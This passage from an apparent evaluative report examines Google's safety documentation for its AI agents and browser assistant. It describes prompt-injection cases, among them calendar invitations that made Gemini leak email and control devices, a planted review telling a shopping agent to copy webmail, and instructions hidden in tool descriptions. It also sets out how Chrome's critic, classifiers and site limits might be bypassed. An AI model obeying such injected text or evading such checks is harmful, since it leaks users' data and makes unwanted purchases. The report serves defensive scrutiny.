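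Antigravity's sandbox for terminal commands was initially disabled by default and available only on macOS, with Linux support to follow, according to Google's documentation as quoted by DeepakNess, a developer who tried it. He soon turned the sandbox off because it repeatedly prompted him to repair the permissions on a folder. This is one person's experience, but it shows why a company might hesitate to impose a sandbox on everyone, and why an optional one may protect few people.

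The defaults for organisations are less cautious. Google Cloud's guide for administrators, *Configure AI developer tools settings*, lists "Always proceed" as the default for terminal commands, so agents run them without asking, and sandbox mode as disabled by default. If these settings apply to Antigravity, as they appear to, a company that keeps the defaults allows more than Google recommended to individuals even at launch. The default may only leave the choice to employees, who could then still pick the stricter mode. Administrators can also restrict the browser to approved sites, which Google suggests as a way to prevent data exfiltration.

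Google announced Antigravity 2.0 on 19 May 2026 (Osmani and Blount, 2026, *What Google I/O '26 means for developing agents on Google Cloud*). The main product became a desktop application for managing agents, separate from the code editor. According to Google's guide to the new version, users can set permissions for each project, including which files, websites and connected tools an agent may use. A developer can give an agent broad access to a hobby project and very little to a client's. Limiting the tools also reduces the danger that Rehberger described, although it doesn't require approval for each use.

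The same guide shows how to schedule tasks. An agent that must ask before each command is of little use when nobody is there to approve them, so people who rely on scheduling will be tempted to relax the review settings. The guide covers the review options but doesn't explain prompt injection. It tells the reader to accept the terms and click "Finish", and to "go with defaults for every step" when installing the editor, which is sound advice only as long as Google keeps the defaults strict.

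### Answers to the seven questions

Google also published a Frontier Safety Framework report at the November launch, but it assesses the Gemini 3 Pro model for severe risks. This section covers Antigravity's own documents.

| Question | Antigravity |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Antigravity itself; Google edited the list in place, and it excludes the browser agent |
| Risks named | Data exfiltration and code execution through prompt injection; data loss in the trust dialog |
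| Safeguards described | Review settings, permitted sites, secure mode, optional sandbox, permissions for each project |
| What Google tested | No safety tests described in the launch post, the terms or the quoted list |
| Results in numbers | None in those documents |
| Outside checks | Mindgard, Pillar Security and Rehberger, who reported flaws to Google; PromptArmor, which published directly |
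| Timing | Setup warning and terms in the first days; list online by 21 November 2025, three days after launch, and reworded by 25 November |

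## Deep Research and Gemini Agent in the Gemini app

Deep Research and Gemini Agent are features of the Gemini app, Google's chatbot for the general public. Deep Research reads web pages, and sometimes the user's own mail and files, and writes a report. Deep Research can get facts wrong, rely on poor sources, or follow instructions hidden in something it reads. Gemini Agent can also send emails, change calendars and buy things, so its mistakes can do harm before the user has read anything.

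Google explains the risks of Gemini Agent fairly clearly to its users, but gives its clearest warnings about Deep Research to developers. Google's help pages and developer guides contain no safety test results for either feature.

### Deep Research as a source of facts

Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024, the day it announced Project Mariner. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes how it works. The user enters a question, and Deep Research proposes a plan that the user can revise or approve. It then searches the web for a few minutes, using what it finds to choose its next searches, and writes a report with links to its sources.

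Approving the plan lets the user correct a misunderstood question, but it can't protect against bad material because the agent hasn't read anything yet. The user can follow the links to check the report afterwards, but this conflicts with the main selling point, Citron's promise to save users hours. Google estimated that saving by comparing the time a person would need to read the same pages with the time Deep Research takes to write its report, so the estimate assumes that users don't read the sources themselves.

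Citron warns in the same post that Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, a separate chat model, "might not work as expected", but does not warn that Deep Research's reports may contain errors. Google later moved Deep Research from Gemini 1.5 Pro to another experimental model and let everyone try it free, according to TechRadar's *Gemini Deep Research just got even smarter*.

The developer version came out a year after the launch and ran on Gemini 3 Pro. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) report that Google trained this version specifically to reduce hallucinations, which are statements the model invents. They also report scores of 46.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions; 66.1% on DeepSearchQA, Google's own test of web research; and 59.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online.

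These scores are more relevant to safety than Mariner's WebVoyager score, since a research tool does most of its harm by being wrong. DeepSearchQA is the most useful of the three. Its 900 tasks require complete lists of answers, so an agent loses marks for including wrong items and for missing right ones. But someone relying on a report needs to know how many of its statements are false and how many of its citations don't support the sentences they follow. Haas and Basu Mallick give neither figure, nor the rate of hallucinations before and after the training. They recommend the agent for financial due diligence and describe a company using it in drug toxicity research, both uses in which an invented fact could be expensive or dangerous.

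Google replaced this version with two new ones in April 2026. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) introduces them as agents built with Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches AI research agents powered by Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the new model scored 85.9 on BrowseComp, which is a large improvement in finding information but not a safety result.

### When the sources include the user's email

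On 5 November 2025 Google began letting Deep Research read Gmail, Drive and Chat. Google's *Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail, Docs, Drive* (2025) describes only one protection, which is that users select the sources. Google's *Gemini Deep Research now integrates with your Workspace content* (2025), published a day later for business and education customers, adds that Deep Research pulls in this material "securely" but does not explain how. Neither announcement mentions any risk.

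The change made hidden instructions much more dangerous. Until then, a malicious web page could spoil a report or perhaps expose a file the user had uploaded. Once the agent could read a mailbox, a page could try to make it leak private messages. The news site The Decoder raised this risk at the time in *Google's Gemini Deep Research feature now taps into Gmail, Drive, and Chat*, noting that researchers had already manipulated ChatGPT's equivalent feature into leaking email data.

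Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* tells developers to be "extremely cautious" about having the agent summarise sensitive internal data while it can also browse the public web. Yet Google had advertised that use to consumers in November, suggesting a competitor report that combined public web data with the user's strategies, spreadsheets and team chats. Google may have better protections in its own app than in a tool that developers configure themselves. If so, those protections would be worth explaining to the people whose mail the agent reads.

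The safety section of Google's *סוכן Deep Research ב-Gemini*, the Hebrew edition of its guide for Gemini API developers, contains similar warnings. Google tells developers to upload only trusted documents, since a malicious file may contain hidden text. It also acknowledges that the agent may process malicious web pages despite its "robust" safety filters, and recommends checking the citations. Checking them could take a long time, because a typical task involves about 80 searches and a task on the Max version up to 160.

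Some of the developer version's defaults are weaker than the app's original design. Plan approval, which Citron presented as part of every task, is off unless the developer turns it on. Google Cloud customers apparently can't use it at all, because it works through follow-up messages, which the Google Cloud version doesn't support. Web search is on by default in both versions. Google Cloud also lists security controls that don't yet work with the preview, including VPC Service Controls, which companies use to stop data from leaving a defined boundary. Companies worried about leaks can at least limit the agent to their own documents.

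Google gives no safety results for Deep Research itself in the launch post, the two November announcements, the December post for developers or these guides. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers the model behind one version of Deep Research but not how the agent handles a mailbox. A document on the feature was clearly feasible, since OpenAI had published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) for its own version in February 2025.

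### Five layers of defence

*Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) is Google's most detailed account of how it protects the Gemini app. It also covers Gemini's features in Workspace, Google's office software. The paper is dated 13 June, five months before Deep Research gained access to Gmail, and doesn't mention Deep Research by name. It describes five layers of defense added to a model that Google had already trained to resist injected text. The hostile email that asks for a salary spreadsheet can illustrate what each layer adds.

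The first layer is a set of classifiers, separate machine learning models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If they find such instructions in every item the user asked about, Gemini refuses to answer. If only some items are affected, Gemini leaves those out. For example, a user who asked for a summary of the day's messages would get a summary of the others. Google was still rolling out these classifiers when it published the post.

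If the classifiers miss the email, the second layer may help. Google surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore any other instructions. This works even on new attacks. But the reminders are only text, so they protect the user only if the model obeys them instead of the attacker.

The third layer covers images and links. Gemini won't load images from outside servers, because an image request can send private data to whoever runs the server. This is probably the strongest of the five protections, since ordinary software can enforce it without recognising an attack. Google also checks links and replaces dangerous ones with the words "suspicious link removed". It has to recognise a link as dangerous first, so this check may work less well on a web address the attacker has just created.

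The fourth layer is confirmation. If the model tries to email the spreadsheet, Gemini should ask the user first. Google gives deleting calendar events as an example but says only that such operations "may" trigger a request, so users can't tell from the post which actions always trigger one.

Finally, Gemini notifies the user when it has blocked something and links to a help article. The notification may make people more careful, but it doesn't stop an attack. A user who sees no notification can't tell whether there was no attack or Gemini missed one.

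Google's post gives no measured results for any of these layers. Its only percentage, the more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware that Gmail blocks, appears in the passage on classifiers and is easy to mistake for their success rate. Google claims that the layers make attacks harder and more expensive, which is plausible. If the classifiers missed one malicious email in ten and the model followed the instructions in one in ten of those, only one in a hundred would reach the confirmation step. But this assumes that the two layers fail independently, and wording that gets past a classifier might well work on the model too.

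### Attacks by calendar invitation

In the June post, Google thanks three researchers who had reported attacks on Gemini that February. *Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. The researchers put hostile text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacks began when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

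The researchers demonstrated 14 harmful outcomes on their own accounts. They got Gemini to delete calendar events, leak emails, stream video of the user and open the windows in an apartment. Because they used real products and devices, their results are stronger evidence than a laboratory simulation.

Nassi and colleagues rated the risks by adapting a security standard from the car industry. They rated an attack's impact by the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3, covering the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time an attacker needs, how often the opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. An attack scores 2.67 if a layman could prepare it on a laptop in under a day and send it at any time, knowing only the victim's email address, and it starts with a routine question to Gemini. That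 score is in the "very likely" band, which begins at 2.4.

They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. (No whole number out of 14 gives 73%, so they presumably counted the threats slightly differently.) The ratings are judgements about what an attack requires and what it could do, not success rates, so an attack rated "very likely" might still fail most of the time.

Nassi and colleagues also estimate that protections could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. The estimate assumes protections that the researchers propose themselves, such as preventing one part of the assistant from triggering another. It is not an assessment of Google's fixes, although the abstract mentions "deployed mitigations" and then says that Google deployed some. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker would need months to prepare. With the proposed protections, every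 type of attack scores 1.17 for likelihood, just below the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If three weeks were enough, the score would rise to 1.33, and the six threats rated as medium, including the theft of emails, would be high again.

Google handled this report much better than Rehberger's on Jules. It met the researchers within two weeks, brought forward work on its defences and wrote a response for them to publish. There, Google says it extended confirmations to more sensitive operations, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for malicious instructions. Nassi and colleagues note that the defences described in Google's June post either did not work against their attacks or were not in place at the time.

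Google's response has two weaknesses. It describes the attacks as "theoretical", although Google had received videos of them working. It also says extensive internal testing confirmed the fixes, but gives no numbers. The tests consisted of rerunning the researchers' prompts and many variations of them. That is a sensible way to check a fix, but it is close to testing against a fixed set of attacks, which Google DeepMind had warned can give a false sense of security.

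### What Gemini Agent's users are told

Google announced an agent mode for the Gemini app in May 2025 and opened Gemini Agent to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. A month before the launch, TestingCatalog reported that the unreleased product had a banner telling users to supervise it closely. Pichai's launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, says Agent works "under your control and guidance". It also claims that Gemini 3 has "increased resistance to prompt injections", but gives no figure.

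The help page is far more informative, and its explanation of prompt injection is the best in Google's consumer documents on agents. Mariner's help page left prompt injection out of its safety section. On Gemini Agent's page, Google explains in plain language that a website, email or document may contain instructions the user can't see, and gives examples of what could follow, such as Agent sending the user's emails to an outside service without their knowledge. Someone with no technical background could understand from this why it is risky to let an agent read a stranger's email.

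Google describes four safeguards for Gemini Agent. Confirmation, refusal of prohibited tasks and user takeover are much the same as Mariner's, though Google lists more actions that require confirmation, including sending messages, changing the user's data and submitting web forms. The new safeguard is that Agent should show its plan, including what information it would share with websites. This could reveal a leak before it happens if the leak is part of the plan, but the plan would not include an instruction that Agent only encounters later on a web page.

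The list of actions that require confirmation includes making changes and sending messages, but not reading. For auto browse, the similar feature in Chrome, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* also lists confirmation before the agent opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. Gemini Agent also has a "Confirm all" button for the tasks in its plan, which saves time but encourages people to approve steps they haven't read.

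According to the help page, if a user asks Agent to work with Gmail in its browser, it may do so even when the user has disconnected Gmail from the app, so disconnecting a service does not reliably keep Agent out of it. The browser also saves sign-in details between sessions, so Agent may still have access to a shop account the user logged in to days earlier while it reads unrelated websites. Google recommends deleting the browser data after sensitive sessions.

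Google tells users not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because they may be offline and unable to stop a mistake. It repeated this advice in May 2026. But the first example on the page conflicts with it. In that example, Agent goes through the user's unread emails every morning at seven, creates tasks and archives whatever seems unimportant. Many users will be asleep then, and unread email is the easiest place for a stranger to put text. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues had warned about attacks that need no action from the victim, because the product processes incoming messages automatically.

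Google doesn't say on the page who pays if Agent books the wrong hotel, a question it addressed for Antigravity in the terms of service. It does expect the user to prevent such mistakes, calling the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk". Nassi and colleagues argue instead that users can't be expected to make up for a system's weaknesses, because most users are not security experts. For this reason, they left one of their own suggestions, a countdown with a cancel button, out of their risk estimates.

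The researchers have the stronger argument here. Supervision can catch a visible mistake, such as the wrong date on a booking form, but it is a poor defence against an attack that Google says may be hidden from the user. Google also designed Agent for tasks that take several minutes or run on a schedule, so close supervision removes much of the reason for using it. Still, Google is right to tell users that the safeguards can fail. For phone apps, Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* goes further and lists an order placed without confirmation and a changed delivery address among the possible errors.

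Outside sources don't provide test results either. The AI Agent Index's *Gemini* entry lists safety evaluations, but they are for the Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The entry describes an assistant that always returns to the user for further instructions, which doesn't fit scheduled tasks. It lists "None found" under known vulnerabilities, although Nassi and colleagues had published their attacks in August 2025 and Google had acknowledged them.

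### Gemini Spark

By August 2026 the app had another agent, Gemini Spark, which can also run code and use the browser on the user's computer, including all the accounts signed in there. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* repeats most of the safety advice for Gemini Agent and adds a warning that a malicious instruction could install software that keeps leaking data. It includes no test results.

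Spark's main new safeguard limits its browsing to websites and actions relevant to the task. This could stop an agent booking a restaurant from opening the user's bank account, even after a successful injection. However, Gemini chooses the sites itself, and Google doesn't explain whether separate software enforces the limit. If the model decides what is relevant, an attacker who misleads it may also be able to change the limit.

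Google describes the exceptions for Spark more precisely than it did for Gemini Agent. It says Spark can make bulk changes to a user's private to-do lists without confirmation but needs approval to edit shared documents. Google also provides links for undoing Spark's changes in Workspace, as Nassi and colleagues had recommended for such assistants. It still advises users to supervise Spark, even though Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once.

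### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | Deep Research | Gemini Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The feature itself, in launch posts and developer guides; separate cards for the models | Gemini Agent itself; the help page is undated and names no model |
| Risks named | None in the launch post or the Gmail announcements; hidden instructions, malicious pages, data exfiltration and poor sources in the developer guides | Prompt injection, exposure of private information, mistakes, scheduled tasks that nobody can stop |
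| Safeguards described | Plan approval, links to sources, choice of sources, safety filters | Confirmation, refusal of prohibited tasks, user takeover, display of the plan, deletion of browser data |
| What Google tested | Research ability | No tests of the feature described |
| Results in numbers | Three capability scores in December 2025; no safety result | None |
| Outside checks | None described | None of Agent itself; Nassi and colleagues attacked earlier Gemini assistants |
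| Timing | Launch post on the day; warnings in guides for the April 2026 version | Launch post on the day; detailed help page online by March 2026 |

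## Gemini in Chrome

Gemini in Chrome is an assistant in the side panel of Google's browser. Since January 2026, its auto browse feature has been able to click, scroll and type on websites for the user. Google described the agent's security design in unusual detail seven weeks before the release. The design looks good as described, because several of its protections can still work after hostile text has misled the model. But Google's posts and help pages on the feature give no failure rates, although Google evidently measures at least one.

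### Design before release

Parker (2025) set out the security design on behalf of the Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, published on 8 December 2025. Gemini in Chrome had been widely available in the US since September, but its ability to act on pages was still in preview. Google launched auto browse for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the US on 28 January 2026, a date confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The feature drew on Project Mariner, according to *Google begins rolling out Chrome's "Auto Browse" AI agent today*.

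Google published its post while it was still preparing the feature, which gave outsiders something specific to examine. The Freedom of the Press Foundation used the post in *Chrome prepares to deploy AI ‘agents’* to warn readers about prompt injection.

Google's launch post, *The new era of browsing*, was much less informative. Its security passage mentions "entirely new defenses" against "new types of online threats" but never names prompt injection. The post also reports that testers had used auto browse to collect tax documents, check bills and renew driving licences. These tasks involve the kinds of financial and legal sites on which Google's help page tells users to be "extra watchful".

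Such sites are riskier when the agent acts on the user's own device. 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) explains that auto browse does this, with only the model running in the cloud, whereas Mariner's later version worked on virtual machines. The agent therefore works in a browser that may already be signed in to the user's bank and email. Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading data on another, but an agent that can read both sites can carry data between them. Parker acknowledges this danger and built much of the design around it.

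### How the layers work

Parker admits that the planner, the model that reads pages and chooses the next action, is "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google trains the planner on known attacks and instructs it to favour the user's request over anything on the page. The other layers are meant for cases where these measures fail.

The most distinctive safeguard is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that reviews each action the planner proposes. The critic receives the user's goal and "metadata" about the action, but not the web page. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner has to try something else. After repeated vetoes, the planner can return control to the user. The critic has less information than the planner, but hidden instructions on the page can't reach it directly.

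Chrome also limits the sites the agent may use. In Parker's design, each task has a set of sites the agent may only read and another on which it may also click and type. An agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and orders them from a grocer would need to type only on the grocer's site. A gating function, which also doesn't see untrusted content, decides which sites are relevant. If part of a page is embedded from a site in neither set, Chrome withholds that part from the model. Another check restricts web addresses that the model writes itself to known public ones, which guards against the leak in the hostile-email example.

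Parker disclosed that Google had not yet built all of this. The first version tracked only the sites on which the agent could act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. Readers therefore can't assume that subscribers got the full design in January. By July, Google was telling users on its help page that the agent restricts itself to relevant websites and actions, but it did not mention separate permissions for reading and acting.

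Chrome asks for confirmation in three situations:

- Before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones, which Chrome identifies from a list.
- Before Google Password Manager signs the user in. The model never gets the password.
- Before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions. Here the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or have the user complete the step.

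A classifier also checks every page for injected instructions while the planner is working, and blocks actions based on content that it classifies as an attack. Chrome's older scam protections run alongside it.

These layers differ in how much they rely on a model's judgement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), advises developers to focus on safeguards that don't use a language model. The list of sensitive sites and the check on web addresses fit that advice well. The site limits fit it only partly, because the browser can enforce them whatever the planner outputs, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant. Even so, Parker says that something besides the misled model sets the limit, which Google left unclear for Gemini Spark.

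### Buying a tent

Suppose a user asks auto browse to buy a two-person tent for under $150 from an outdoor shop. The user is signed in to the shop and, in another tab, to webmail. An attacker has posted a review of the tent with instructions for AI agents to open the user's mail and copy recent messages to another website.

Auto browse first shows the user its plan, but at that point the agent hasn't opened the page with the review.

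When the page loads, Chrome should withhold an advertisement in an unrelated company's frame, but it won't withhold the review, which is part of the shop's own page. Other companies' content can also get through. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) points out that when an outside company's script writes text directly into the main page, the browser treats that text as the site's own. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's usual method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Iqbal analysed Chrome's published design and did not test an attack on Chrome, but the objection follows from how browsers work.

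The classifier may flag the review as an attack, especially if the review contains a blunt command. A review written to look like ordinary shopping advice is harder to catch, and Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag everything.

If the planner follows the instructions in the review, it will propose opening the webmail. The gating function and the critic should both block this because reading email has nothing to do with buying a tent. They only have to detect that the action doesn't fit the request, not that the review is hostile, which makes them useful against attacks that Google has never seen.

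The site limits help less if the task involves email. The user might have asked for "the tent my sister recommended in her message", which makes the webmail relevant. The agent may then have private messages in its context while it is allowed to type on the shop's site. If the review contains an instruction to paste one into the shop's public question form, the site limits as Parker describes them would not stop the agent, because the form is on a permitted site. The critic might still reject the action, and Chrome is meant to ask the user before the agent submits a form.

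In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five agentic browsers for this kind of leak and found that private data crossed from one site to another even without an attack. Their remedy labels each piece of data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on a different one. On their own benchmark, this stopped all the leaks in an open-source browser and added about 2% to 6% to the running time. These results are evidence about the general problem, not Chrome's defences, but they suggest that tracking individual pieces of data would be safer than approving whole sites for a task.

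An attacker with a more modest aim is more likely to succeed. Suppose the review claims that the only genuine version of the tent comes from one seller, who is a fraud. The user asked for a tent to be added to the basket, so the critic is unlikely to block that action. It has no access to the page and may not detect that the seller has changed.

The critic's isolation may also be incomplete. Parker writes that web content can't poison the critic "directly" but doesn't define the metadata it receives. If that metadata includes text the planner wrote after reading the review, some of the attacker's wording could reach the critic.

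In Parker's illustration, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to take over. This is better than the short explanation in the sample code for Computer Use, because the user sees the real page. As with the kettle, though, a user who expects a purchase may not check the seller. According to Google's help page, the user is responsible if the purchase goes wrong.

### Google has a number it doesn't publish

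Google tests the agent with an automated system that builds malicious websites in a sandbox. Security researchers write the initial attacks, and language models then produce variations. Google prioritizes attacks that could reach many people, such as through social media posts or advertisements, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as by triggering a payment or stealing a password.

Parker writes that the attack success rate in these tests gives engineers immediate feedback on each change. Google has therefore measured this rate for Chrome's agent, probably repeatedly, but doesn't report it here. For Mariner and Jules, readers couldn't tell whether Google had made a comparable measurement.

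Parker's post and the help page also don't report how often the classifier or critic blocks a legitimate action, how often the agent fails to ask before a payment, or what share of its actions needs confirmation. The last figure matters because frequent requests can lead to approval fatigue, where users approve actions without checking them. Ultra subscribers can run up to 200 tasks a day and, according to the July help page, approve each one before it starts.

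A published attack success rate would need to come with its method, as with the capability scores for Computer Use. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports rates of 21.7% and 1.2% for the same recorded runs, depending on what counts as success. The higher rate counts every use of the tool the attacker wanted the agent to use, while the lower counts only cases in which the agent also used it in the way the attacker wanted. Anthropic has published attack figures for its own browser agent, so commercial caution doesn't necessarily prevent publication.

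In the outside benchmark *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro in 62.2% of attacks on browser tasks, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5.4, the next most vulnerable model. The test used a research setup without Chrome's protections, so it doesn't show how often an attack on auto browse would succeed. But Google built auto browse on Gemini 3, and if the figure is even roughly right, the planner needs the other layers to stop many attacks. Instructions planted in reviews on the target website worked less well than other kinds, which is mildly reassuring for the tent buyer.

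### Outside findings and the bounty

The clearest outside finding about Gemini in Chrome comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It found that a malicious browser extension with only basic permissions could run its own code inside the Gemini panel, without having to persuade the model. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reports that the attacker could then turn on the camera and microphone, take screenshots of websites and read files on the computer. Unit 42 told Google about the flaw in October 2025, and Google released a fix in early January 2026.

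None of the layers in Parker's post addresses this attack. The critic reviews what the planner proposes, but the extension didn't use the planner. It exploited the privileges Google had given the panel so that the assistant could work. Google fixed the flaw before it released auto browse and before Unit 42 published its findings.

Google also invites outsiders to attack the agent, and pays up to $20,000 for serious breaches. According to The Hacker News, these include injections that:

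- make the agent carry out a rogue action without confirmation;
- send out sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to refuse;
- get past a protection that should have stopped the attack.

These conditions are useful because they show which failures Google accepts as its own. The word "effective" is well chosen because it could cover a confirmation request too vague for the user to understand. But the example of the fraudulent tent seller might not qualify if the user saw the payment page and went ahead.

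Rewards in the agent category are modest by Chrome's standards. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google cut many standard Chrome rewards in 2026, after a surge in bug reports written with AI, but still offers up to $250,000 for a complete exploit of the browser. The article doesn't mention the agent category.

A bounty invites testing but can't replace test results. If Google published the number of valid reports and the protections they got past, readers would learn something about how well the design holds up. Iqbal's paper is a good model for reporting results. On 1,091 real pages with planted attacks, 12.8% got through the planner in Iqbal's system, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. Those that got through Iqbal's planner led at most to a request for the user's consent. Iqbal also reports that the system disrupted 3.7% of tasks, and released the code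 and the attacks.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In the same month as Parker's post, the advisory firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. According to Decision Marketing's *Gartner urges brands to block agentic AI browsers ‘now’*, the analysts behind the advice, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, argued that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. They were also concerned about costly mistakes and the loss of company data.

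Gartner's definition covered any browser with an AI sidebar and an agent that can act on websites. Its examples included Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Thurrott's *Gartner* pointed out that Microsoft Edge already fitted this definition and that Google was racing to make Chrome fit it too. Chrome met the definition a few weeks later with auto browse.

Parker's post answers part of Gartner's concern by describing protections against injected instructions, though it doesn't mention Gartner. These protections don't address one of Gartner's scenarios, in which employees have the browser complete their mandatory cybersecurity training. The critic would presumably allow this, because the agent would be doing what the user wanted. The risk comes from the employee, so the employer has to manage it through its own rules and settings.

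Google Cloud later took nearly the opposite position in its marketing to businesses, calling the browser "one of the easiest and safest places for employees and agents to collaborate". It argues that Chrome already applies an organisation's access rules to its employees. This is an advantage over an unfamiliar browser that the IT department doesn't manage, but those rules are not evidence of how often an injected instruction succeeds on a site the employee is allowed to visit.

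Gartner's advice was a defensible starting point for a security manager who had no failure rates, though it was crude, since a company could allow an agent on a few low-risk sites and block it elsewhere. Parker's design is good reason to think Chrome is safer than an agent without these layers, but it doesn't show whether Chrome is safe enough for the company's payroll system.

### Changes during 2026

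Google expanded auto browse during the year. Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that by October it was available to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in India on computers and Android phones. Sood reports in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (2026) that Gemini Spark gained access to the browser at the end of July, including saved credentials if the user gives permission.

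In the April version of the help page, users submitted a request and watched the agent begin. By July, Google asked them to check the plan and click "Start Task", which lets them correct errors before any harm occurs. The page also had a clearer warning that Gemini chooses the sites and may share personal information with them.

However, Google's explanation of data sharing became less direct. In April, Google warned that sharing information from a chat with websites "can create privacy risks", particularly with connected apps such as Google Workspace. In July, it said that Gemini may use data from those apps to complete tasks "more accurately" and may share the user's information with a site. The July version explains more fully what happens to the data but no longer describes this as a risk. Both versions explain prompt injection well, in much the same words as Gemini Agent's page, and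 state that the safeguards don't guarantee protection.

Google was blunter with developers in June 2026, when the Chrome team published guidance on WebMCP, a way for websites to offer functions directly to AI agents. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes the team's statement that it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Attackers can put instructions in a function's description or in the results it returns, and even an honest site's function may return a user review that contains them. Parker had already planned for content from such tools by separating calls that read data from calls that change something.

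By November 2026, Google had also described the defences of Gemini's cloud browsing agent, which is separate from Chrome's, in *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*. Its action checker compares the original request, the steps taken so far and the exact details of the next action. Those details could help it notice a changed seller better than Chrome's critic can, but they may also contain text from an attacker. Google reports that before launch its specialist teams hid instructions in documents, emails and web pages and found "real gaps", and that it used these findings to strengthen the defences. As with Chrome, it gives no success rates from before or after the fixes.

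### Answers to the seven questions

| Question | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|
| Product and version | The agent and the browser's protections around it; the design post describes some parts that Google had not yet built |
| Risks named | Prompt injection, data exfiltration, unwanted purchases, mistakes, sharing of personal information |
| Safeguards described | Separate critic, site limits, confirmation, user takeover, injection classifier, restrictions on web addresses |
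| What Google tested | The agent's resistance to automatically generated attacks on malicious test sites |
| Results in numbers | None in the design post, launch post or help page |
| Outside checks | Unit 42 found a flaw in the panel; Iqbal analysed the published design; a bounty of up to $20,000 is open to researchers |
| Timing | Design post seven weeks before auto browse launched; detailed help page online by April 2026 |

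## Google's papers on agent security

Most of Google's documents on its agents describe safeguards without showing how well they work. Two papers on agent security came out in May 2025. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) sets out the principles that Google wants agents to follow. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how often hidden instructions succeed against Gemini. Figures of this kind are missing for Mariner, Computer Use and Jules, and the paper's own figures are for a model in a test setup, not for any of those products.

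### Two risks and three principles

Díaz and colleagues divide the risks of agents into rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. A rogue action is anything an agent does that is unintended, harmful or against policy. Prompt injection is a key cause of rogue actions, but an agent can also take one without an attacker. If a user asks it to "email Mike about the project update", it may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential material. Disclosure usually involves an attacker who gets the agent to retrieve private data and leak it, for example inside a web address. The categories overlap, since an agent that forwards a salary spreadsheet to a stranger has both taken a rogue action and disclosed sensitive data.

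They also describe a danger that outlasts the task, because many agents remember earlier conversations. If an agent summarises a malicious document and stores a hidden instruction from it as a "fact", that instruction can influence later, unrelated work. A user who checked the original summary might have found nothing wrong with it.

The paper has three principles:

- **Human controllers.** Every agent has identifiable people in charge of it. The system must distinguish their instructions from everything else it reads, and ask them before critical or irreversible actions.
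- **Limited powers.** An agent has only the permissions that its current task requires. An agent helping with creative writing, for example, shouldn't be able to delete files.
- **Observable actions.** People can see what the agent does and, where feasible, how it plans, through logs of its inputs, tool calls and outputs.

These are sensible standards, and Google's products meet them unevenly. Jules does fairly well on observable actions because it has a live feed and permanent session records. It did badly on limited powers in Johann Rehberger's tests, where the machine it ran on could connect to any outside address.

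Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, objects that nobody can fully implement the principle of human controllers yet. In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, Willison (2025) points out that Díaz and colleagues ask developers whether their agent can "clearly distinguish" trusted from untrusted input, as if a solution existed, when the only correct answer is no. Díaz and colleagues do concede soon afterwards that current language models don't rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. Google calls the paper an "aspirational framework", which is fair, and its principles can't be read as a description of what any product does.

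### Fixed rules and model judgement

Google's strategy for meeting these standards combines fixed rules with defences that use AI models. A policy engine, ordinary software outside the model, applies the rules. It checks each action before the agent carries it out and allows it, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. If the tent in the Chrome example cost $140, the engine would require confirmation, whatever the agent had read in a review. Such a rule produces the same result every time, so Google can test it, and it limits what a misled agent can spend in one purchase.

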